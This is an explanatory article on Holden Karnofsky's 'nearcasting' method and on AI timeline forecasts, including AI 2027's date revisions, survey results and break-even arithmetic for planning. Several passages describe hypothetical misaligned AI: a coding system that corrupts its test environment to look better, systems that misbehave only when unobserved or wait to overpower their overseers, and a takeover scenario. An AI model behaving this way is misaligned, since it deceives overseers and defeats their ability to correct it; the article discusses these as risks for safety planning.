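# Nearcasting and scenario forecasting for transformative AI

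## What nearcasting is and where it came from

Nearcasting is a way of reasoning about very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone has built it. People who use it assume that such AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, then work out what would follow and what people should do. The American grant-maker Holden Karnofsky introduced the word in August 2022. The method overlaps with scenario forecasting, which means describing a possible course of events in some detail to see what the people involved would have to do.

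Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later the funder Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw billions of dollars in grants in areas including pandemics, farm animals and AI safety, according to Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. His wife is the president of Anthropic, a leading AI company, and he raises this conflict of interest himself.

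Karnofsky could not settle which AI grants would help, because many actions that look good on one theory of how AI will develop look harmful on another. If powerful AI is very hard to control, a funder should pay for persuasion and for agreements among companies and governments to go slowly. If control is fairly easy, the greater worry is who gets the technology first, and the funder should help whichever countries or companies seem likely to use it wisely. These programmes conflict, because backing a favoured company speeds up the race, while a general call for caution may hold back careful companies more than careless ones. Karnofsky thought that either programme could use a huge amount of money and talent if somebody had good arguments for the view behind it, but nobody did. Estimates of the risk ranged, as he saw it, from about 1% to about 99%. *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, the opening page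 of his series on the subject, says that powerful AI might arrive "some indeterminate number of decades from now".

### The definition and the name

Karnofsky's approach avoids having to predict when transformative AI will arrive. He defines nearcasting as "trying to answer key strategic questions about transformative AI" while assuming that key events, such as its development, "will happen in a world that is otherwise relatively similar to today's".

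A nearcast assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world similar to today's, and an early date is only the most obvious way for that to happen. Karnofsky mostly works with the version in which transformative AI "will be developed soon", by methods like those AI companies already use, but he says expressly that other versions are possible. A nearcast would still apply if the world stayed much as it is for twenty years and then got transformative AI. It would fit badly if an unfamiliar line of research produced the technology next year, in the middle of a world war.

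The name is modeled on "nowcasting". The American statistics site FiveThirtyEight published a Now-Cast, which projected "who would win the election if it were held today". That is easier than predicting the result on election day, because the forecaster can ignore anything that may happen before then. Karnofsky wanted to simplify AI forecasting in a similar way. He thought that imagining transformative AI today was "a bit much", so he imagined it in a world close to today's. Elsewhere he compares the approach to asking which destination a ship is pointing at now and leaving the question of where it will end up for later.

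Karnofsky had earlier suggested a forerunner of nearcasting, in which somebody would write up an "anytime alignment" strategy describing the literal steps a developer would take if it suddenly became clear that existing techniques could produce transformative AI within a few months. The writer would attach a probability of catastrophe to the plan, show it to people who disagreed, and try to find out why. Karnofsky granted that the situation might not be likely, but he was struck by how little anyone could say about it. He said there were no plausible proposals for what an AI company should generally do if it found itself close to transformative AI.

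Karnofsky writes his nearcasts in the present tense and leaves out most of his usual caveats. When he writes that "the alignment problem is difficult," he means only that it is difficult in the scenario he finds easiest to imagine.

### The ideas behind it

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Automated customer service, Karnofsky's stock example of an early application, could make a great deal of money without being transformative. The kind he has in mind is PASTA, his abbreviation for a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", which is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. For example, it could read the research on batteries, design the next experiments, interpret the results, and do the same for the chips it runs on. In the interview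 with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky argues that one can make the entire case for serious concern while assuming that AI never exceeds the most capable people, because its owners can copy it, which they can't do with people.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and misaligned AI pursues goals they did not intend. Ordinary training can produce misalignment. Developers reward a system for behaviour that looks good to a judge, human or automated, and sometimes the judge is wrong. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, gives the example of a system that writes code and also corrupts the environment in which the code runs, so that the code appears to perform better than it does. If the judge misses this, the reward strengthens the behaviour, along with a general tendency to look for tricks that judges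 miss. Penalising the tricks that judges catch may not solve the problem, because it could teach the system to misbehave only where nobody will notice, or to wait until it can overpower the people in charge.

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Writers disagree about which speeds count as fast or slow. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a "soft" takeoff as lasting years or decades. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates a slow takeoff with an economy that grows by 10 to 30% a year before accelerating further, and a fast one with a leap in ability over days or even hours. Karnofsky has at times used "fast" for a transition of five to ten years. A workable convention is to call a takeoff fast if it takes months and slow if it takes years or decades.

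Whether nearcasts are worth making depends on the speed of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, people can see what goes wrong with one generation of systems and fix it before the next. Karnofsky told Wiblin in July 2023 that he sympathised with those who would rather adapt to events, and that he would be tempted to work on other problems if he thought adapting would be possible. He expected the step from nearly human-level AI to systems that advance science very rapidly to take something like months or years. He said much of the case for telling stories in advance depends on the theory that things could move a lot faster than anyone expects.

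A nearcast also differs from more common kinds of forecast. A date forecast estimates when something will happen, either as a probability distribution over time or as a single figure drawn from one. When Karnofsky wrote the series, he thought PASTA was more likely than not this century and gave it a more than 10% chance within about fifteen years. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a catastrophe if transformative AI arrives before 2030. In a scenario, the author describes a course of events for what it illustrates, not necessarily because it is probable. A nearcast assumes its condition is met and focuses on what would follow, often with the help of a scenario.

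### The series

Karnofsky built on the work of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had described step by step how a fictional AI company named Magma might train transformative AI with then-current methods and end up with systems that seize control from humanity. Most earlier writing on alignment had dealt with more abstract problems, such as the difficulty of formalising what people value. Karnofsky reused Magma and many of Cotra's assumptions in the following pieces.

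1. Karnofsky's *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022), the introduction of 25 August, defines the method and describes the situation in which Magma finds itself.
2. The alignment piece, which Karnofsky published four days later, asks how Magma could keep its own systems from being misaligned when it has between six months and two years to take special measures. He judges the risk "serious but not inevitable".
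3. His *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, also from 2022, takes up the deployment problem: what a developer should do with powerful AI, and when, while others may deploy dangerous systems. It adds a second fictional actor, a monitoring body named IAIA, and follows the pair through three phases.
4. The failure story, Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), appeared on 13 January. Companies in it train away every misbehaviour they can see, read the falling count of incidents as proof of safety, and go on handing work to systems that have merely learned not to get caught.
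5. Two success stories show how things might go well, one with a relatively gradual takeoff and the other with a more abrupt one. Both require a leading AI company and a standards-and-monitoring organisation to make a lot of good choices.
6. *Success without dignity* asks what happens without so much good conduct. Karnofsky supposes that the groups working on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow and produce no great surprises, and still sees a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

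The last piece answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in the field. Karnofsky says that he is describing things that could work and that critics will easily name ways for them to fail. He has the impression that most successful human ventures look messy up close, and he concludes from this that ordinary, imperfect work on safety can still improve the odds.

In the alignment and deployment pieces, Karnofsky sets out options and gives reasons for and against them, which a reader can dispute one by one. The failure story, by contrast, is meant to help readers visualise possibilities, and he refers them elsewhere for the arguments. He also warns that its details are very unlikely to match the future, since he chose them to make the story concrete. The story's vividness is therefore not evidence that it is probable.

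### An early objection

One of the first readers to comment on the introduction called the name "pretty fake". The reader argued that nowcasting is a real discipline because election analysts and meteorologists have a record of successful forecasts and get decent feedback on their errors. Nearcasting has no such record and gets poor feedback, so in the reader's view a name that recalls forecasting gives it unearned credibility. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, while admitting that it was also imperfect, but Karnofsky kept his own term.

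The objection seems right about the evidence. An election nowcast can draw on polls, in which pollsters ask people roughly what the nowcast estimates, how they would vote today. A nearcast can't draw on similar data about a company with transformative AI, because no such company exists. Nearcasting borrows nowcasting's simplification of holding the world fixed, but it lacks the accuracy that good data give a nowcast. Karnofsky claimed only that the older term had inspired his. He hoped that people who repeated the exercise over the years would learn something from how their conclusions changed, but he would not call even that a "good" feedback loop.

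Another early commenter thought the approach was worth exploring but wanted researchers to compensate for its lack of a track record by stating their assumptions, tracking each argument and its rebuttals, and collecting viewpoints systematically. These practices would at least let an outsider find the step where a nearcast goes wrong, though they could not show that the remaining steps are right.

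### The question in late 2026

When Karnofsky coined the term, he proposed treating a possibly distant event as if it were close. At least some of the people who do this work now think it is closer than they did then. In the July 2023 interview, Wiblin suggested that the strange developments they were discussing might come as early as 2027, which as of October 2026 is less than three months away. Karnofsky called that imaginable but said they could also take thirty years.

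On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 timelines update* that the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI, tentatively planned to revise its views on timelines and takeoff speeds every quarter. In one of the group's scenarios, which the blog Astral Codex Ten presented in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly in the late 2020s, "as the world shoots toward an intelligence explosion". One group's expectations do not settle the date, but a planner who takes them seriously now has to prepare for transformative AI to arrive while today's companies and governments are still operating. In 2022, that timing was mainly a simplifying assumption.

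## Choosing between a date forecast, a conditional forecast and a scenario

A nearcaster doesn't try to predict when transformative AI will arrive, but most readers want to know, so they easily mistake a conditional forecast or a scenario for a date forecast. In 2025 many people read a scenario with a year in its title as a firm prediction for that year, and they later took longer timelines from the same writers as a retraction.

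### What each one claims

A full date forecast gives, for any date t, the probability P(T ≤ t) that transformative AI has arrived by then, where T is its arrival time. It may never arrive, so the probabilities of it arriving in each year can add up to less than 100%.

A date forecast depends heavily on what counts as arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites an expert survey that gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of the full automation of labour by 2116. The second date is almost seventy years later, and full automation requires businesses to put the machines to work.

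Transformative AI arrives only once, so events can rarely refute a probability distribution over its arrival date outright. If it arrives in 2040, a forecaster who gave that year 3% wasn't shown to be wrong, though one who gave it 10% did better. Forecasters also learn from each year that passes without it. If 2027 ends without it, a forecaster who gave that year 14% only has to make a small correction, spreading the 14% over the remaining possibilities, while one who gave it 90% has good reason to doubt the reasoning behind the forecast.

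A conditional forecast has the form P(X | T falls in a given period), where X is some outcome and T is the date transformative AI arrives. Nobody can check it unless the condition comes true. If transformative AI does not arrive before 2030, every forecast that assumed arrival by then goes untested, whether it was good or bad.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by choosing conditions that will be settled soon. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record, to predict how much AI would speed up its own development, conditional on several hypothetical evaluation results. An evaluator could obtain such a result long before anyone agrees that transformative AI has arrived. Eighteen people are too few to tell us much about expert opinion,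 but the design seems good.

A forecaster who conditions on an early arrival should also consider what else that arrival implies, rather than change the date and hold everything else fixed. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, that is evidence that something close to today's methods was enough, which should affect the forecaster's probability of X.

A scenario is a single path through a sequence of events. Each event the author adds can only lower its probability. Ten steps that are each 80% likely, given the steps before them, have a joint probability of about 11%. Some detail will almost certainly be false, so a scenario taken literally is easy to refute. It is more useful to ask whether the important events are happening in roughly the order and at the pace that the author described.

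Even a scenario that follows the most likely path can mislead by being too normal. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a forecaster, supposes that each month has a 3% chance of some very strange event. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave the event out every month, although the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%.

### How they fit together

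The law of total probability connects dates with outcomes. Divide the future into periods that don't overlap and that cover every possibility, including no arrival at all. Then

P(X) = the sum, over all periods, of P(T in the period) × P(X | T in the period).

Suppose that X is a catastrophe caused by AI, and that a forecaster holds the following views. The figures are invented.

| Arrival | Probability of arrival then | Probability of catastrophe if so | Product |
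|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Middle | 35% | 15% | 5.25% |
| Late or never | 40% | 8% | 3.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.95% |

The overall probability is about 16%. Early arrival has only a one-in-four chance but accounts for nearly half of the danger, so this forecaster might reasonably prepare for it while thinking it unlikely.

A second forecaster might accept every figure in the catastrophe column but expect AI sooner, with 60% on early, 25% on middle and 15% on late or never. Her total is about 23%. A third, who also accepts that column, puts 5% on early, 25% on middle and 70% on late or never, and gets about 11%. If these two compare only their totals, they will seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about dates. They could still agree on what to do if AI arrives early.

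Two people may also share a median forecast of 2035 for transformative AI while one expects a catastrophe and the other a boom. Further argument about dates won't resolve that disagreement.

A nearcaster works mostly on the conditional part of the sum. A scenario is one path inside one row of the table, so it doesn't supply a number for the sum by itself. It may help a forecaster choose one by showing a way for things to go wrong or right that the forecaster had overlooked.

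### Mode and median

People like to reduce a distribution to a single year, but there is more than one way to do it. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI the following chances of arriving in each year, with smaller chances in each later year.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 14% |
| 2028 | 12% | 26% |
| 2029 | 10% | 36% |
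| 2030 | 8% | 44% |
| 2031 | 7% | 51% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median is 2031, the year the cumulative probability first passes 50%. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still be 86% sure that the AI won't arrive then. Distributions over AI arrival often have this skew, since the AI can't arrive in the past but can be delayed for decades.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* adds another figure that people confuse with the median. Forecasters get this figure by setting every input of a computer model to its median value. The resulting date may differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs in which the inputs vary. For example, suppose one step must finish before another can start, and each has a median duration of one year but might take much longer. If both durations follow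 an exponential distribution, the standard one for waiting times, the median for the pair is about 2.4 years, whereas adding the two medians gives 2 years.

### What the year in AI 2027 meant

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional company that comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027. Within about a year it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, but granted that it was one of many possible futures.

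The year 2027 was originally the median forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence) of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled writing the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Lifland's own median at the time was 2038, so he was writing a story in which AGI arrived eleven years earlier than his median.

When *AI 2027* was published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. His co-author Scott Alexander acknowledged this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and said they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would be annoying. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. A long scenario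 ties elections, chip supplies and spy operations to particular months, so its date is harder to revise than a probability distribution and tends to lag behind its writers' views.

The table tracks the two authors' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project compiled the figures up to January 2026. The April 2026 figures are approximate and were calculated by subtracting the year-and-a-half shift in the medians that Kokotajlo reported that month.

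| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 (August) | 2033 (July) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved to a later date in July 2025 partly because the group had corrected errors in its forecasting model. Kokotajlo wrote in November that events seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The move to earlier dates in April 2026 had a lot to do with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed him enough that he lowered the horizon he thought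 necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one.

### How the press reported the changes

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Kokotajlo's remark of November 2025. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods", and wrote that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not come this decade. Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which is closer to even odds of AGI this decade. No detailed scenario is likely to happen exactly as described, so Marcus was right when he objected, on the scenario's first appearance, that the future would very probably not follow it. But that doesn't show that the forecast's distribution over dates was bad.

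More coverage followed the release of a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old model's. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (2026), a Romanian article based on a Guardian report, said that autonomous coding was now expected in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" date and that other team members expected later ones. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), a Hungarian article, left out that qualification and gave the early 2030s as the earliest possible time, although the forecasters had given earlier dates a substantial probability.

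In its clarification of 27 January 2026, the group complained that several newspapers had implied that the authors were confident about 2027, which they never were. Some had compared the old mode with the new model's date at median settings, or with Kokotajlo's new medians. Some had also credited Kokotajlo with later dates that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

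The error continued after the clarification. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median in January was actually December 2030, and he had since moved it earlier.

The authors are partly to blame. They conceded that they hadn't reported the old medians or the new mode very prominently. They didn't add a note to the scenario's opening page explaining that 2027 was the modal year until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the title began circulating. Most people will probably take a scenario named after a year as a date forecast.

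### A condition hidden in the date

In August 2026, AI Futures Project found that its forecasts were ambiguous. They could mean when AI milestones would actually occur, or when they would occur if nobody slowed progress down. The supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns, but in practice they had given this little thought, and some had forecast as if there would be none. They decided that from then on their dates would be conditional on progress "as fast as is technically feasible". Their median dates had moved slightly earlier since April.

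The condition matters when reading the next update. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%.

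Suppose, for illustration, that "likely" means 60%, that a deliberate slowdown has a 30% chance, and that it would cut the probability for 2027 to 10%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so an outcome that is likely without a slowdown is slightly less likely than not overall. A policymaker deciding whether to slow AI down wants the 60%, because it is the probability if governments and companies do nothing. An investor or a school board probably wants the 45%.

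The main evidence for the November update was a METR report on Anthropic, whose main figures appear in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. METR spent eleven weeks with access to internal data and staff, and estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on a combined index of tests 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A rate near 1.1 would be much weaker grounds for moving a forecast by years. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but called that figure a guess.

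Other readers of the same evidence changed their forecasts less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quoted Lifland as saying that his median for the superhuman researcher had dropped from about 2030 to 2027, but put the chance of reaching it in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on real work inside those companies. He found that it handled much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest, and that the length of task it could do reliably at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than in *AI 2027*. Both disagreements are about T and don't bear directly on what would follow if the superhuman researcher did arrive.

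### Surveys that condition on AI progress

Most surveys about AI ask for dates or overall probabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for both the probability of each scenario and forecasts conditional on it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They paid participants, who took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

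The respondents read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
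- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers compress years of research into months or days.

An ability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios described what AI can do and left open how widely people would use it. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and conditional on each scenario. The researchers checked whether each respondent's probabilities added up to one and whether the conditional forecasts were consistent with the overall ones, and invited respondents to revise answers that failed.

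Economists on average gave a 38.6% chance of slow progress, 47.4% of moderate progress and 14.0% of rapid progress. Superforecasters were more sceptical, giving a 45.0% chance of slow progress and 12.6% of rapid progress. The public gave an 18.1% chance of rapid progress.

The median forecasts for annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) were as follows.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
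|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario barely affects the overall figures because it has so little weight in them. If we treat the economists' medians as averages, which is only roughly right, 14% of 3.3 plus 86% of 2.4 gives about 2.5. Someone who saw only the overall forecast would not learn that economists expect rapid progress would lower the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall to AI.

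Economists also expect much less from the rapid scenario than Karnofsky expects from PASTA, although the AI researchers in that scenario resemble the ones he describes. The 3.5% annual growth the economists forecast has precedents in the decades after the Second World War and would hardly amount to a new industrial revolution. But they were unsure, and their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.0% and 7.0%.

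The Forecasting Research Institute had used the same three-way question in an earlier expert panel. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, objects that respondents had to choose one of the three scenarios and could not answer "none of these". The law of total probability requires categories that cover every case. Karger and colleagues meet this requirement by asking which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, so a world in which AI stalls completely counts as slow progress. This keeps the arithmetic sound but makes the conditions vaguer, and the 14% is not the probability that everything in the rapid description comes true.

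Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in experts' long-run economic forecasts. Most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. He thought forecasters mostly share the same economic logic and differ over whether very capable AI will arrive, much like the two forecasters above with their totals of 11% and 23%. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, about 3%, so the finding may not apply to experts more widely.

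## Deciding whether to plan for an early arrival

People who prepare for transformative AI in the next few years give up things that would help if it came later. A researcher who takes a job now doesn't finish a doctorate, and a foundation that spends its money by 2028 has less to spend in 2040. A planner therefore needs a reason to favour the early case beyond the fact that it could happen. Karnofsky offered several in his 2022 list of the benefits of nearcasting, all of which he called speculative. These reasons apply whenever transformative AI arrives in a world like today's, but they apply most if it arrives early.

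### Karnofsky's reasons

A near arrival is easier to picture than a distant one. If powerful AI appears suddenly in a familiar world, an analyst can concentrate on a few large decisions, such as whether Magma should deploy one very capable system. In a more gradual transition, Magma might decide many times a year whether to release a system slightly more dangerous than those already on sale. Karnofsky thought it was easier to work out the large decisions first and generalise from them.

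Scenarios that are easy to imagine can mislead, though. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the familiar-world case a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. In a second scenario, AI speeds up the whole economy first, and people learn to manage AI agents by trial and error. In a third, it first changes how people find information and make decisions together. Plans that rely on today's institutions might be out of date in either of the last two. The paper argues that the silent version is doubtful because technology rarely advances in big jumps and current systems already seem close to changing a lot. It also raises the concern that this version gets too much attention because it is easier to visualise.

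That is a good argument against treating a nearcast as the most probable future. Karnofsky largely agreed, since he expected the real transition to be less abrupt than the one in his scenario. The argument is weaker against starting with the nearcast, as long as the analyst also considers the other cases.

Karnofsky saw the nearcast as a starting point. An analyst would work out the best actions for a world like today's, then ask which expected differences would change the answer. This works well if the differences are few, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, describes many that could exist by 2035. The United States would have held two more presidential elections, other companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might be in double figures. Writing in March 2026, Ord points out that the transformer, the design behind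 today's language models, did not exist nine years earlier. An analyst can adjust a plan for one such change but would struggle to adjust it for all of them together.

Some conclusions will stay valid longer than others. Karnofsky compares this to the difference between predicting that the world will warm over several decades, which is reasonable, and predicting rain on a particular day a few weeks away, which isn't. The conclusion that developers need a way to detect misbehaviour that their AI systems hide would probably still hold after a change of president, but advice about which official to brief would not.

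One argument for planning for an early arrival is that it leaves people the least time to react, so whatever they have thought through beforehand is worth most. But they must also be able to act on it. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor consider a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. People who work on AI safety would be fairly rich in that world because of investments in AI companies, but they probably couldn't spend most of the money usefully in time, since new projects and researchers take a while to become productive. This objection applies less to nearcasting, which needs few resources. MacAskill and Taylor include detailed plans based on existing techniques among the work that is most valuable if AI comes soon.

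Karnofsky also expected an early arrival to take most of the world by surprise, giving the few people already paying attention unusual influence. Ord agrees that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for it. He thinks the professionals who already work on the transition hedge strongly against early AI, and may even be betting on it. If so, most governments still neglect the early case, but people in the field, where most readers of nearcasts work, neglect it less.

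The last benefit Karnofsky lists, weak feedback from repeating the exercise, doesn't depend on AI arriving early. But it requires analysts to record why they reached each conclusion, so that when a conclusion changes, they can tell whether the world changed or only their judgment did.

### The break-even calculation

The claim that early arrival deserves extra effort is easier to argue about as a calculation. Let p be the probability of early arrival. Leverage is how much a unit of effort today changes the outcome in a given kind of future. Call it E if transformative AI arrives early and L if it arrives later or never. The next unit of effort does more good in preparing for the early case when

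p × E > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as E / L > (1 − p) / p.

Suppose a researcher can spend a year preparing for either early or later arrival of AI, and the work helps only if AI arrives when expected. Preparing for early arrival would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points if AI arrives early, and preparing for later arrival would cut it by 0.01 points if AI arrives later. If early arrival has a 20% chance, the expected reduction is 0.008 points for both options, so the researcher could reasonably choose either. At that probability, preparing for early arrival is the better choice only if it would reduce risk by more than four times as much in its scenario as the alternative would in its own.

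| Probability of early arrival | Leverage ratio at which the two cases tie |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 |
| 25% | 3 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |

The leverage advantage needed to justify planning for an early arrival changes fastest at low probabilities. Someone who raises their probability of an early arrival from 10% to 20% needs less than half the advantage they needed before, and at 50% any advantage is enough.

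The rule applies to the next unit of effort, so it doesn't imply that everyone should work on the case it favors. As more people prepare for early arrival, they use up the best opportunities and E falls. If every doubling of effort on a case brings the same improvement, the best share of effort for the early case is pE / (pE + (1 − p)L). If p is 20% and E is three times L, the early case fails the break-even test but should still get about 43% of the total effort. The calculation treats each piece of work as useful in only one case, although a method for catching misbehaving AI could help in both.

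### What probability to use

The forecasts published in 2026 describe different events, so a planner can't simply average their dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

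Anyone who quotes 2050 alone leaves out the condition. Multiplying the medians gives, very roughly, a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the date by which the panel would give unconditional even odds is later than 2050.

The same experts gave higher probabilities when asked about AI's effects than when asked about AGI. On average, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would be as significant as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be even more significant, on the level of the rise of humans. Together, these make a 35% chance of something close to transformative AI, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians, but the wording of the question clearly affects the answers a lot.

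The panel may also be too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main figures from the latest results, published in September 2026. The researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years sooner than in the group's 2023 survey. Their date for the automation of every occupation was again far later, 2098, and the group is not sure why. The researchers answered in December 2024, 21 months before the results were published. About 10% of those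 invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

Forecasters on Metaculus give earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each question requires a single system to pass a set of tests, which for the second question includes assembling a model car. A system could pass them all without changing the world much. Ord instead defines his event as the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

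| Forecasters | Event | Condition | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" system passes its tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" passes its tests | None | October 2032 |
| Toby Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over the world and double the rate of progress | None | 2038 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted (wording of the 2023 survey) | 2042 |
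| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

Most of these forecasters are less certain than a single date suggests. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he told Wiblin in July 2026 that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours compared five kinds of forecaster and found that all of them had moved to earlier dates in recent years. It judged none of them especially reliable and placed AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion. Experts know the technology but have no record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, so there's no good way to tell which group deserves the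 most weight.

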